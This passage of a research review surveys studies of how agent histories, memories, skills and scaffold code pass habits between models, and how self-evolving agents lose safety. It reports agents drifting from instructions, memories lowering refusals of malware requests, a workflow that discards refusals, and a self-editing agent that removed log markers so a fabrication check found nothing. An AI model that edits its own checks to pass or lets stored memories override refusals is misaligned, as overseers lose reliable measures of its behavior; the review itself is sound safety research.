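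Shortening the history weakened the transfer. One version left out the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. In another, Qwen3.5-27B summarized each earlier session. For the larger Qwen model in Web Shopping, π for mentions of the budget fell from 0.89 with the full history to 0.30 without the reasoning and 0.19 with summaries. For query length, it fell less, from 0.85 to 0.70 and 0.46 respectively. The smaller drop without the reasoning is unsurprising, because the history still contained the old queries for the model to copy.

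Replacing the full history with summaries helped the larger Qwen model but hurt the smaller one. Averaged over the three environments, the larger model succeeded in 23.7% of sessions after inheriting the smaller one's full history and in 29.9% with summaries, still well below the 43.3% it managed by itself. The smaller model dropped from 28.6% with the larger one's full history to 14.7% with summaries, losing most of what it had gained from the full history. The summaries may have removed useful facts as well as good habits. When the models alternated several times, summarizing only the weaker model's sessions worked better than passing on everything in all 16 combinations of models, environment and order.

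A weaker model's history can even help a stronger one. On a set of physics problems, DeepSeek improved from 44.9% to 52.7% after inheriting work by Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek often hit the answer-length limit when it worked alone, but did so less than half as often with the inherited history.

### Inheriting a departure from instructions

Query length is a harmless habit, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a behavior closer to misconduct. In its simulation, an agent manages a fund with instructions to maximize profit, while others send it messages urging it to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually shifted toward reducing emissions. The newer models tested followed the instructions almost perfectly over 30 steps.

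The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed. Their instructions were still to maximize profit, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from that goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the instructions consistently. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Many of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought for the earlier goal.

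A test with an empty history would have found almost nothing wrong with these models. However, the takeover test under pressure used a single run by GPT-4o-mini, and results in a second simulation of a hospital emergency room depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.1 also did well, which shows that a model can disregard a bad history.

### Memory written by another model

More often, a new model has to work from what the old one stored. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, compared four ways of doing this:

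- The full history, which the model reads in its entirety.
- The full history in small pieces, of which a search program retrieves a few for each question.
- Notes in ordinary language, which a model writes by condensing the history.
- Records in a fixed format, such as `project-A | deadline | Friday`, for which a model fills in the values.

The experiment used 48 made-up histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from training or easily guess them. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote notes and fixed-format records. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and records and from the other model's.

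| Format | Model answering | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other's | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Fixed-format records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Fixed-format records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

It hardly mattered which model had written the records in the fixed format, but it mattered a great deal for notes, mainly because Qwen wrote better ones. Both models answered about 47% of the questions correctly from Qwen's notes and only 34% to 38% from Llama's. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 64.5%. The models seem to have had little trouble with each other's style, but neither could recover facts that the other had left out.

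This also explains why two of the four hypotheses failed. Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray recorded their predictions in a signed file, with a threshold of five percentage points for each:

| Prediction | Estimate in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes lose performance when another model wrote them | −1.47 | Not supported |
| Notes lose more than fixed-format records | −1.51 | Not supported |
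| A half-updated search index is less accurate than a fully updated one | +6.95 | Supported |
| Repair with the original history works better than repair from the notes alone | +8.90 | Supported |

The plan averaged the two directions, so Llama's gain canceled Qwen's loss. A user who switched from Llama to Qwen would still have had a serious problem.

The third prediction concerns the search program, which converts each piece of text into a list of numbers and looks for lists similar to the question's. When the researchers updated the program that makes these lists, accuracy rose by 11.90 points if they reconverted all the old text, but by only 4.96 if they reconverted half. No error message appeared, because the lists had the same length in both versions. In an agent that stores instructions this way, such an update could change how often an old instruction reaches the prompt, even if the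 instruction and the main model stay the same.

The fixed format did so well partly because the researchers designed it for the kinds of facts in these histories. An agent with more varied work would encounter facts that don't fit any of the fields. The models also read the records differently from the notes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

### Repairing inherited notes

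Goyal and Ray then had the new model repair the notes it had inherited. A repair counted as successful if the new model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Given only the old notes, the new model failed for all 48 histories in both directions, at each of three budgets.

With the original history available, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama succeeded for none because it reached its output limit before finishing. The researchers could repair the other kinds of memory cheaply and mechanically, by converting the search index again or rebuilding the fixed-format records. These repairs reached the 90% target for every history.

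Missing information explains the failure with Llama's notes, but probably not the failure with Qwen's, because Llama already got better results with Qwen's notes than with its own. Llama's rewriting must have made Qwen's notes worse. In a separate test, each model restated the other's notes in its own style. Llama dropped exact codes in 46% of its rewrites, and neither model's accuracy improved.

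An attempt to correct an agent could fail for the same reason. If a note does not record why an instruction was given, a new model cannot find out by rewriting the note. It would need the original session, which may no longer exist.

### From histories and notes to skills and code

These experiments do not directly show what happens with skills or scaffold code. A history contains hundreds of examples of the old model at work, while a skill may contain only a few lines of instructions. The summaries in Choi and colleagues' work are closer to a skill file, and they carried habits over less strongly. The notes in Goyal and Ray's work contained facts, which a model can use without adopting habits.

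Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested files meant to influence an agent's conduct. One described the agent as an assistant that never bends the rules, and another recorded three times it had resisted pressure to cut corners. Three models received the same files and made workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields, often under pressure from a manager or a deadline. Over 5,760 runs, including control conditions, the files raised Gemma4-31B's rule-following rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 97.1%. They had no detectable effect on GLM-5.3-Flash (−0.2 points) or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (+1.2 points).

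So the same instructions can matter for one model and not for another, even when they are always in the prompt. But all three models followed the rules more than 90% of the time without the files, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also wrote the files themselves. The effect might be larger for a file that pushes a model toward something it would not otherwise do, such as a memory that weakens its refusals. Asking the agents about their principles would not have revealed any difference, because every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

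Unfinished work can influence a new model even without a record of how the work was done. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through coding tasks. They always kept the edited files, but in some runs they deleted the record of how the old model had produced them.

| New model | Old model | New model alone | Files and history | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
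| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Deleting the history moved each new model's success rate part of the way toward the rate it had alone. The files accounted for the remaining difference. However, these are task scores, and a half-finished repair affects them whether or not the new model copies the earlier model's habits.

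Agents can also follow the example of existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add a function to a small web application. The agents had to make choices that did not affect whether the program worked, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. Without examples, all four agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code, again in 359 of 360 runs.

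The agents were right to copy the existing code, since their instructions asked them to follow existing conventions. But this means a convention can outlast the model that introduced it, because the next model reads the old code and writes more like it. Agents followed three examples 96% of the time when the examples were in closely related files, but only 4% of the time when they were in files for another part of the application. A written rule could override the existing code. In one test, all 60 runs adopted the new convention when the rule was in the agent's standing instruction file, compared with none of 60 without it.

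Agents copy bad code too. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed pieces of code from real C and C++ projects and had agents write replacements. The replacements were secure 35.4 percentage points less often on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. In a second experiment, with new web applications, insecure neighboring code lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 points compared with no neighboring code.

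Warnings about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. In a review of their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited another place in the project 76.5% of the time. A retrained model may therefore recognize a bad practice in an old script and still reproduce it in a new one.

An agent that edits its own scaffold also works from existing code, so it might copy old habits in the same way. Neither study tested this. The code came from ordinary software projects, and the researchers, not an earlier version of the agent, decided what the examples contained.

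### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with an agent that has a measurable habit, such as deleting files without asking. The agent would write its own skills and scaffold code while running on one model. Researchers would then replace or retrain the model, discard the old history, and measure the habit twice, once with the old skills and code and once with skills and code the new model wrote. The measure π would show how far the old skills and code moved the new model back toward the old habit. Repeating the test with only the old skills, and then with only the old code, would show which of them was responsible.

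There seems to be no published study of this kind. Research on moving skills between models generally reports success rates, as *WikiSkill* (2026) does. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in coding ability comes from each part of an agent. Among 10 models and 10 scaffolds, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing of the two for 5%. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 2% to 39% for the scaffold. They also concern only ability, so control code that approves every permission request might barely affect them.

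## Training the model together with its skills

Swapping in a different model only approximates retraining the original, because retraining starts from the weights that produced the files, and the files may even be in the prompt during training. Researchers have trained models alongside skill libraries and changing scaffolds. Their goal was to raise scores rather than correct behavior, but their results bear on what a model keeps when its skills are removed.

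Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes an attempt more or less likely to recur according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

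### Keeping the skills in the prompt

In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a skill library present throughout:

1. The model attempts tasks, such as the household chores in ALFWorld. OpenAI's o3, acting as a teacher, turns the successes into strategies and the failures into short lessons.
2. The teacher writes demonstrations of an agent choosing and applying these skills, and the smaller model learns to imitate them.
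3. GRPO training begins. Every prompt contains the general skills and up to six specific ones that resemble the task.
4. At regular intervals, the teacher reads failures from the kinds of task where the success rate is below 40%, then adds or revises skills.

The library grew from 55 skills to 100. The trained agent solved 89.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, while a model trained with GRPO but without skills solved 77.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the skills, but the comparison model had not learned from the teacher's demonstrations either. When they kept the library but left out the demonstrations, the agent solved only 65.2% of the tasks, fewer than the model without skills. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) raises the same problem about this kind of research, since you can't tell from a reward for finishing the task whether the skills or the model improved.

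The demonstrations seem to have taught the model to use its library. Yu and colleagues took their shared ALFWorld library from *SkillRL*. Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained with that library, did worse with it than with no skills. Qwen3-8B and the trained model differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

Xia and colleagues also replaced the library with raw records of earlier attempts, which lowered the success rate to 61.7%. This does not show how the finished model would perform with neither the library nor the records. The best evidence on that comes from researchers who wanted to remove the skills.

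### Absorbing skills into the weights

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *SKILL0* that when a model follows a skill in its prompt, "competence resides in the context, not in the model". They started with the library from *SkillRL* and withdrew it in stages during training. For ALFWorld, the model could have up to six skill files in the first stage, three in the second and none in the last. Every ten training steps, the system tested the model with and without each file on matching tasks, dropped files that no longer helped and kept the most useful of the rest, up to the limit. The benefit of a skill rose at first, as the model learned to use it, and later fell back toward zero.

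The researchers then tested the finished models both ways. These are the ALFWorld success rates for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| How training withdrew the skills | Tested with skills | Tested without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Kept only the most useful files at each stage | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Kept files up to the limit even if they no longer helped | 81.6% | 78.9% |
| Chose which files to keep at random | 76.6% | 62.9% |

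Removing the skills after training with the full method did not hurt performance, but removing them lowered it by 12 to 13 points when the full library had stayed available throughout training. Deleting a skill file can therefore remove part of an agent's behavior or have no measurable effect, depending on how its model was trained. Li puts skills absorbed through training in the same class as adapters, so a user who wanted to remove one would have no file to delete.

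*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to depend less on its skills. For each task, the model makes some attempts with the skill and some without. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the skill and 50% without, the 30-point gap measures its dependence on the skill. Training then lowers the advantage of attempts with the skill and raises that of attempts without it, in proportion to the gap. The resulting model solved 90.6% of the ALFWorld tasks without skills, compared with 85.9% for a model trained with *SKILL0*. However, Lu and colleagues, who developed *SKILL0*, report 89.8% for a different model of about the same size, so the margin is uncertain.

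This training discourages the model from depending on skills, but the model may still follow a skill it no longer needs when that skill appears in the prompt. The skills used in training were all meant to help, so the model had no practice in disregarding a bad one.

How much a model retains after its skills are removed also depends on what the skills contain. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software with three kinds of skill, then tested it without any. Skills that explained when and why a repair strategy applies, without naming any code, led to an average success rate of 38.3% on three benchmarks. The average was 34.1% after training with a bank of general advice and 32.7% after training with hints close to the answer. Plain GRPO, with twice as many training attempts, reached 35.3%. The hints had raised success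 during training, but they let the model skip steps it had to do itself in the test, such as finding the faulty code.

### Training inside a changing scaffold

Tang and colleagues also changed the scaffold as the model learned. At the start of each of two training periods, GPT-5.6 Sol read the model's recent attempts and proposed new tools and hooks, here meaning code that sends the model feedback as it works. The system adopted a proposal if it raised the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training, and lowered neither. The model then trained in the revised scaffold. A separate model wrote these tools and hooks, but the trained model worked with them as it would with artifacts it had made itself.

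After training, the researchers compared this model with one trained in the basic scaffold. Both had trained with the explanatory skills. The researchers tested each model in both scaffolds, without any skills.

| Benchmark | Trained in basic, tested in basic | Trained in basic, tested in improved | Trained in changing, tested in basic | Trained in changing, tested in improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
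| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 57.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 28.0% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 37.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 34.6% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

The two models performed almost equally in the basic scaffold. The model that had trained with the new tools gained 4.7 to 7.7 points from them, and the other gained 2.0 to 5.3. Much of what the first model had learned was evidently how to work with its scaffold, which helped little elsewhere. Tang and colleagues trained each model only once, so the gaps might differ somewhat in another training run.

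An old scaffold can also work for a new model that trains inside it. When the researchers restarted training from the original weights and kept the finished scaffold fixed, the new model scored within one point of the first on all three benchmarks.

Other joint methods have outperformed training only the weights or revising only the scaffold. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one model in up to eight versions of a scaffold at a time, while Claude Opus 4.7 proposed further versions. The agent solved 27.6% of 110 recent software problems, compared with 20.3% when only the weights changed and 21.2% when only the scaffold did. *JoMoHa* (2026) also reports an advantage for joint training. Developers may come to train this way routinely. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas expect their company's scaffold to perform better as new models are trained around it.

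A scaffold may stop suiting its model as training continues. Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *VACE*, give the example of a skill that makes an agent answer after a single search. Training may improve the model's reasoning about what it finds, but the skill can still make it stop too soon. The researchers alternated training with revisions to the skills and instructions, and tested each revision with the updated weights. Of 44 revisions, 17 lowered the score. One cut accuracy on 53 questions from 60.4% to 49.1%, a loss of six correct answers. This shows that a reasonable response to past failures can be wrong for the current weights, but because the revisions were new, it does not show that old files hold a retrained model back. According to *WHALE* (2026), a small weight update can also make a previously fruitless search for scaffold improvements succeed.

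### Following, ignoring and absorbing

Training with files present can make a model better at following them, as the demonstrations in *SkillRL* apparently did, but it can also make a model ignore them. In the second training period of the experiment by Tang and colleagues, a model with a fixed scaffold ran fewer and fewer tests on its own repairs, despite having a testing tool and repeated reminders in the scaffold. The reward depended only on whether the final repair worked, so running the tests was not directly rewarded. In the version with a changing scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol dealt with this by changing the tool that prepares a repair so that it ran the tests automatically, which moved into code a good practice that the weights were losing.

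For someone correcting a bad habit, learning to ignore a file could be the goal. GRPO can teach this only if some attempts in a group show the habit and others do not. If the habit appears with probability p in each of eight independent attempts, a formula that Chen and colleagues use for success and failure gives the chance of a mixed group:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

In the earlier invented example, the retrained model deleted files without asking 2% of the time in a clean scaffold and 60% of the time with the old note in its prompt. Only about 15% of groups would be mixed in the clean scaffold, compared with 98% with the note. If a developer wants the model to disregard such notes, both the developer and the model would therefore learn little from more training in a clean scaffold.

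This doesn't work for the control code that answers "yes" in the user's place. If the reward depends on the user's real approval, every attempt fails unless the model deletes nothing. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that when a scaffold rejects valid tool requests, training may teach the model to work around the fault, but the fault stays in the code.

Files can also affect the weights through training data. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes a cycle in which a better scaffold produces cleaner records of the agent's work, and training on those records produces a stronger model. In *HarnessX* (2026), a model trained on records from successive versions of its scaffold reached a best success rate of 41.7% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, compared with 37.4% when only the scaffold changed. The paper attributes the gain to the model absorbing strategies that the scaffolds had introduced.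 That is plausible, but a comparison with a frozen model cannot separate this effect from the other benefits of training.

An unwanted habit might enter the weights by the same route. Suppose an agent reads the note "No need to ask first", deletes some files without asking, and finishes its task. The record counts as a success, so a developer may train on it. If the training example includes the note, the model practices following such notes. If the developer removes the note, perhaps because future prompts will not contain it, the model practices deleting files without being told it may. Deleting the note from the user's machine would not undo this training. *CoTrace* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a successful record can be a poor training example, for instance if it contains leaked answers. Selecting records by task success alone would also fail to catch that the agent didn't ask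 the user. The evidence for this route so far concerns useful strategies, and bad habits might be easier or harder to pass on this way.

### A direct test

None of these experiments trains a behavior out of a model and then returns the model to a scaffold that still encodes the behavior. Tang and colleagues used nearly the right design, comparing two sets of weights in two scaffolds, but they measured successful repairs. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing old and new combinations of model and scaffold under matched conditions. To test a correction this way, researchers would start with Σ, the saved scaffold of an agent with a countable habit, such as deleting files without asking. They would confirm that some of the agent's own files encode the habit, then retrain the model in a clean scaffold, Σ₀, until the habit had almost gone. Finally, they would put the new weights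 θ′ into Σ without the old conversation history and count how often the habit appeared on new tasks.

The result would be hard to interpret without these control groups:

| Weights | Scaffold | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Σ | How common the habit was before the correction |
| θ′ | Σ₀ | Whether the correction worked without the files |
| θ′ | Σ with the habit edited out | Whether having any files at all changes the rate |
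| θ after equally long training on something unrelated | Σ | Whether any further training would weaken the habit |
| θ after the same correction with Σ present | Σ | Whether training with the files present works better |

If h stands for how often the habit appears, the share that comes back with the files has the same form as the measure π for inherited histories:

(h(θ′, Σ) − h(θ′, Σ₀)) / (h(θ, Σ) − h(θ′, Σ₀))

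With invented rates of 90% before the correction, 2% in the clean scaffold and 31% with the old files, the share is 29/88, or about a third. Distinguishing 31% from 2% would usually take about 25 independent runs per group, but distinguishing 5% from 2% would take about 600. The researchers would also need to repeat the retraining several times, since one training run may happen to remove a habit more thoroughly than another.

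A further stage could test whether the habit of deleting files without asking spreads through training data. The researchers would collect successful records from the old agent in Σ, remove the notes and skills from them, and use them to train a model that did not already have the habit. They would train a second copy of that model on records from the same agent after editing the habit out of its files. If, in a clean scaffold, the first copy more often deleted files without asking than the second did, the habit would have passed from the files into the weights.

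Much of what such a test needs already exists. Tang and colleagues have released their trained weights, scaffold, training code and data, and their model is small enough for many research groups to retrain. But their scaffold came from another model, so the agent would first have to write its own files.

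## Safety losses caused by self-written memories, tools and code

Researchers have tested whether an agent's files can make a well-behaved model less safe without changing its weights, but they have not yet paired a corrected model with its old files.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the term misevolution for harmful, unintended changes in an agent that improves itself. These changes can happen without an attacker. The researchers looked for misevolution in the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the sequence of steps in which the scaffold calls the model.

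In the tests that changed model weights, models trained on coding problems they had generated themselves became better at coding but less safe. One model with 7 billion parameters refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before this training and 0.6% afterwards, although the researchers found nothing harmful in the training data. Further training can therefore remove safe behavior by accident. The other tests did not change the weights.

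### Memories of successful work

SE-Agent is a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into strategies and adds them to later prompts. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave the model 160 requests for malware, first with a one-line standing instruction and then with the strategies and memories added.

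With memories from ordinary software repair in its prompt, the model refused 87 of 160 requests (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%) without them. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Most of the remaining answers were probably irrelevant or incomplete code, which the judging model marked lower.

The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. The second prompt was longer and told the model to use the memories to help complete the task. Either difference might have made the model more compliant.

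Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect of length. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks on websites or in simulated households, then received harmful ones. The proportion of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. In a further test, the researchers replaced the memories with extra standing instructions of the same length. These are the results for harmful tasks in a web browser:

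| Model | No memories | With memories | Equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories seems to matter much more than their length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that memories of completed tasks record how to act but almost never when to refuse. They read the cases in which memories had made a safe response unsafe. Most involved either a generic procedure, such as opening a container and putting something in it, or a step that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house.

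In the other cases, the memories had just taught the agent the right output format. The agent had been safe before only because it could not complete the task. These make up 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in competence. A user would still be worse off, since the agent now carries out harmful requests that it used to fail to complete.

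### Following past ratings

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt contained six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, followed by a new request. In one case, refunds had earned high ratings in the past interactions, and the agent issued a refund when a customer asked about the exchange policy. In another, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

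None of the seven models responded unsafely without the records. With the records, in one of three runs, GPT-5 responded unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so these figures measure how models respond to misleading memories, not how often agents accumulate them.

In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 conversations. Its rate of unsafe responses stayed near the starting level until about the sixtieth conversation, then jumped. Shortly before the jump, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so one good rating may have been enough to change its behavior. However, under the published prompt, the simulated customer gives the agent high ratings only for lying about a product. If this run used similar feedback, the ratings directly rewarded bad conduct.

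In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on the original study, repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models. In a third condition, they added a warning to the prompt. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for six of the models, averaged over the four fields.

| Model | No memories | With memories | With memories and a warning |
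|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other five models also became much less safe with the memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only exception, but Zhao and colleagues found that records of harmless tasks made the same model less safe. A model may reject a high rating as a reason to give a refund and still be influenced by a long series of examples in which the agent did as the user asked.

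### Tools reused where they do not fit

To test self-written tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. During the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool and store it. The second task contained a security risk. In one pair, the agent wrote a function to check whether a web address belonged to a given domain, condensed here:

```
def check_domain_match(parsed_url, domain):
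    return parsed_url["netloc"].endswith(domain)
```

The stored function compares only the end of a site's name, so in the second task it accepted a hostile site whose name ended in the same letters as the trusted one.

Other tools worked correctly for their original task but were unsafe when reused for a different one. An agent using GPT-4.1 wrote a function to make two folders identical, which the user had requested for use on a test system. When the user later wanted to update one settings file in a live system, the agent chose the same function, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. Another tool removed names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent reused it on medical records, but it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

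Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In slightly more than half of these failures, the tool was insecure. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. The study did not include agents that wrote new code for the second task for comparison, so some of the 65.5% may reflect how often models write insecure code in general. The prompt also told the agents that creating helpful tools would earn a reward.

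Liu and colleagues found lower rates with newer models, from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate of zero they report before the agents could store tools is not a useful baseline, because their measure counts a failure only if the agent reuses a stored tool.

Agents can also adopt tools that other people wrote, and so make an attacker's harmful code a lasting part of their own tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 altered copies, and asked six models to package them as tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the copies. The prompt told the models to rely mainly on each project's introductory file and to use the code only for reference, which makes the failures less surprising. In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, newer models still accepted 82% to 95% of such projects.

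### A workflow that discards refusals

The workflow test used AFlow, a program that searches for better sequences of model calls. The search began with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow had the model write three answers separately and then choose one. Accuracy on a set of programming exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

On the malware requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to select the more detailed answer. In one case, it selected a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message saying it had.

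A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the three attempts are independent and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048

This gives 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. Still, a step that selects among answers can remove most refusals without making any single attempt less safe.

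### A check that stopped working

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves coding agents by having them edit their own code, produced a different kind of failure when Zhang and colleagues used it to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fault was that the model, when given a very long prompt, sometimes wrote out a tool request and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case, it reported that all the tests had passed when none had run.

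The scaffold put markers in its log whenever a tool really ran. A separate program then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three coding tasks and could score up to 2 points. One descendant scored 1.67, partly by removing invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after only two code changes in its lineage, but it had removed the markers from the log despite an instruction not to change them. The search therefore found nothing, even though the model still invented results.

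This is objective hacking, a self-modification that raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The agent could not see the program that did the search, and Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more common when the agent could see it. The edit replaced the markers with a more structured record, which might have been an attempt to tidy the log, so it does not show that the agent intended to cheat.

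In either case, a developer who retrained the model to stop inventing results but kept this scaffold would see a perfect score whether or not the retraining had worked.

### Tracing a failure to one change

A fall in the average score after self-modification does not prove that a particular file caused a particular failure. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the work by Shao's team. Their benchmark has 48 series of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In the first part of each series, the assistant can change its files in response to feedback. The researchers then prevent further changes and test the assistant on tasks that it could complete safely.

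Each assistant is paired with a twin that uses the same model but never changes its files. A failure counts only if the twin stays safe and a judging model traces the failure to an earlier change in the assistant's files. In one example, feedback on an early task led the assistant to add a standing instruction that was useful at the time. Because of this instruction, it later gave someone access details they did not need, while the twin withheld them.

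The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and let each assistant change only one part of its setup, which was either its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. All nine combinations of model and editable part produced failures of this kind, and in eight of them the assistant also completed more tasks than its twin.

These results show that harmless requests can lead recent models to produce harmful files, but they do not measure how often this happens. The benchmark repeatedly rewords tasks to find failures, and it starts with safety tests that the unmodified assistant has already passed.

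### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of the problems they found. For memory, they told the model to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decision. For the workflow, they changed the step that chooses among answers by adding an instruction to avoid unsafe ones. The last column shows the share of the safety loss that each remedy reversed, calculated from their figures.

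| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, after self-training | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memories of coding work | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Records of past ratings | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Further training on about 1,000 examples of safe behavior, the remedy for the weights, recovered the largest share of lost safety, but the loss there was much smaller. The warning about memories did not reduce the agent's success on the 50 coding problems, but most of the safety loss remained.

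Warnings worked better against other people's malicious code. When the prompt asked models to assess whether a project was safe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, scanning each tool before storing it and having a model review it again before each reuse.

Liu and colleagues found that a warning had uneven benefits among newer models. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe reuse of its own tools from 56% to 16% and its acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects fell from 86% to 3%, but its rate of unsafe reuse stayed at 40%. Kimi K2's rate of unsafe reuse rose from 40% to 52%, a difference of only three cases out of 25.

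Agents could also store examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that such memories made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Das and colleagues instead propose monitoring the model's written reasoning, because assistants that had changed their files reasoned about safety differently than unmodified copies did. They report that this monitoring catches unsafe behavior with few false alarms.

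### Would a better-trained model resist the same files?

In the tests of memory and workflows, the same weights were safer without the agent's additions, so the harmful change was outside the model. But the additions affected behavior through the model, and another model might have responded to them differently. None of these studies retrained a model and then gave it the same files.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that training can greatly change how some files affect a model. The misleading records that led most models to give needless refunds had no effect on it. But it reused its own tools unsafely in 10 of 25 cases, compared with 6 for GPT-5.2, possibly because it did not reread their code before calling them.

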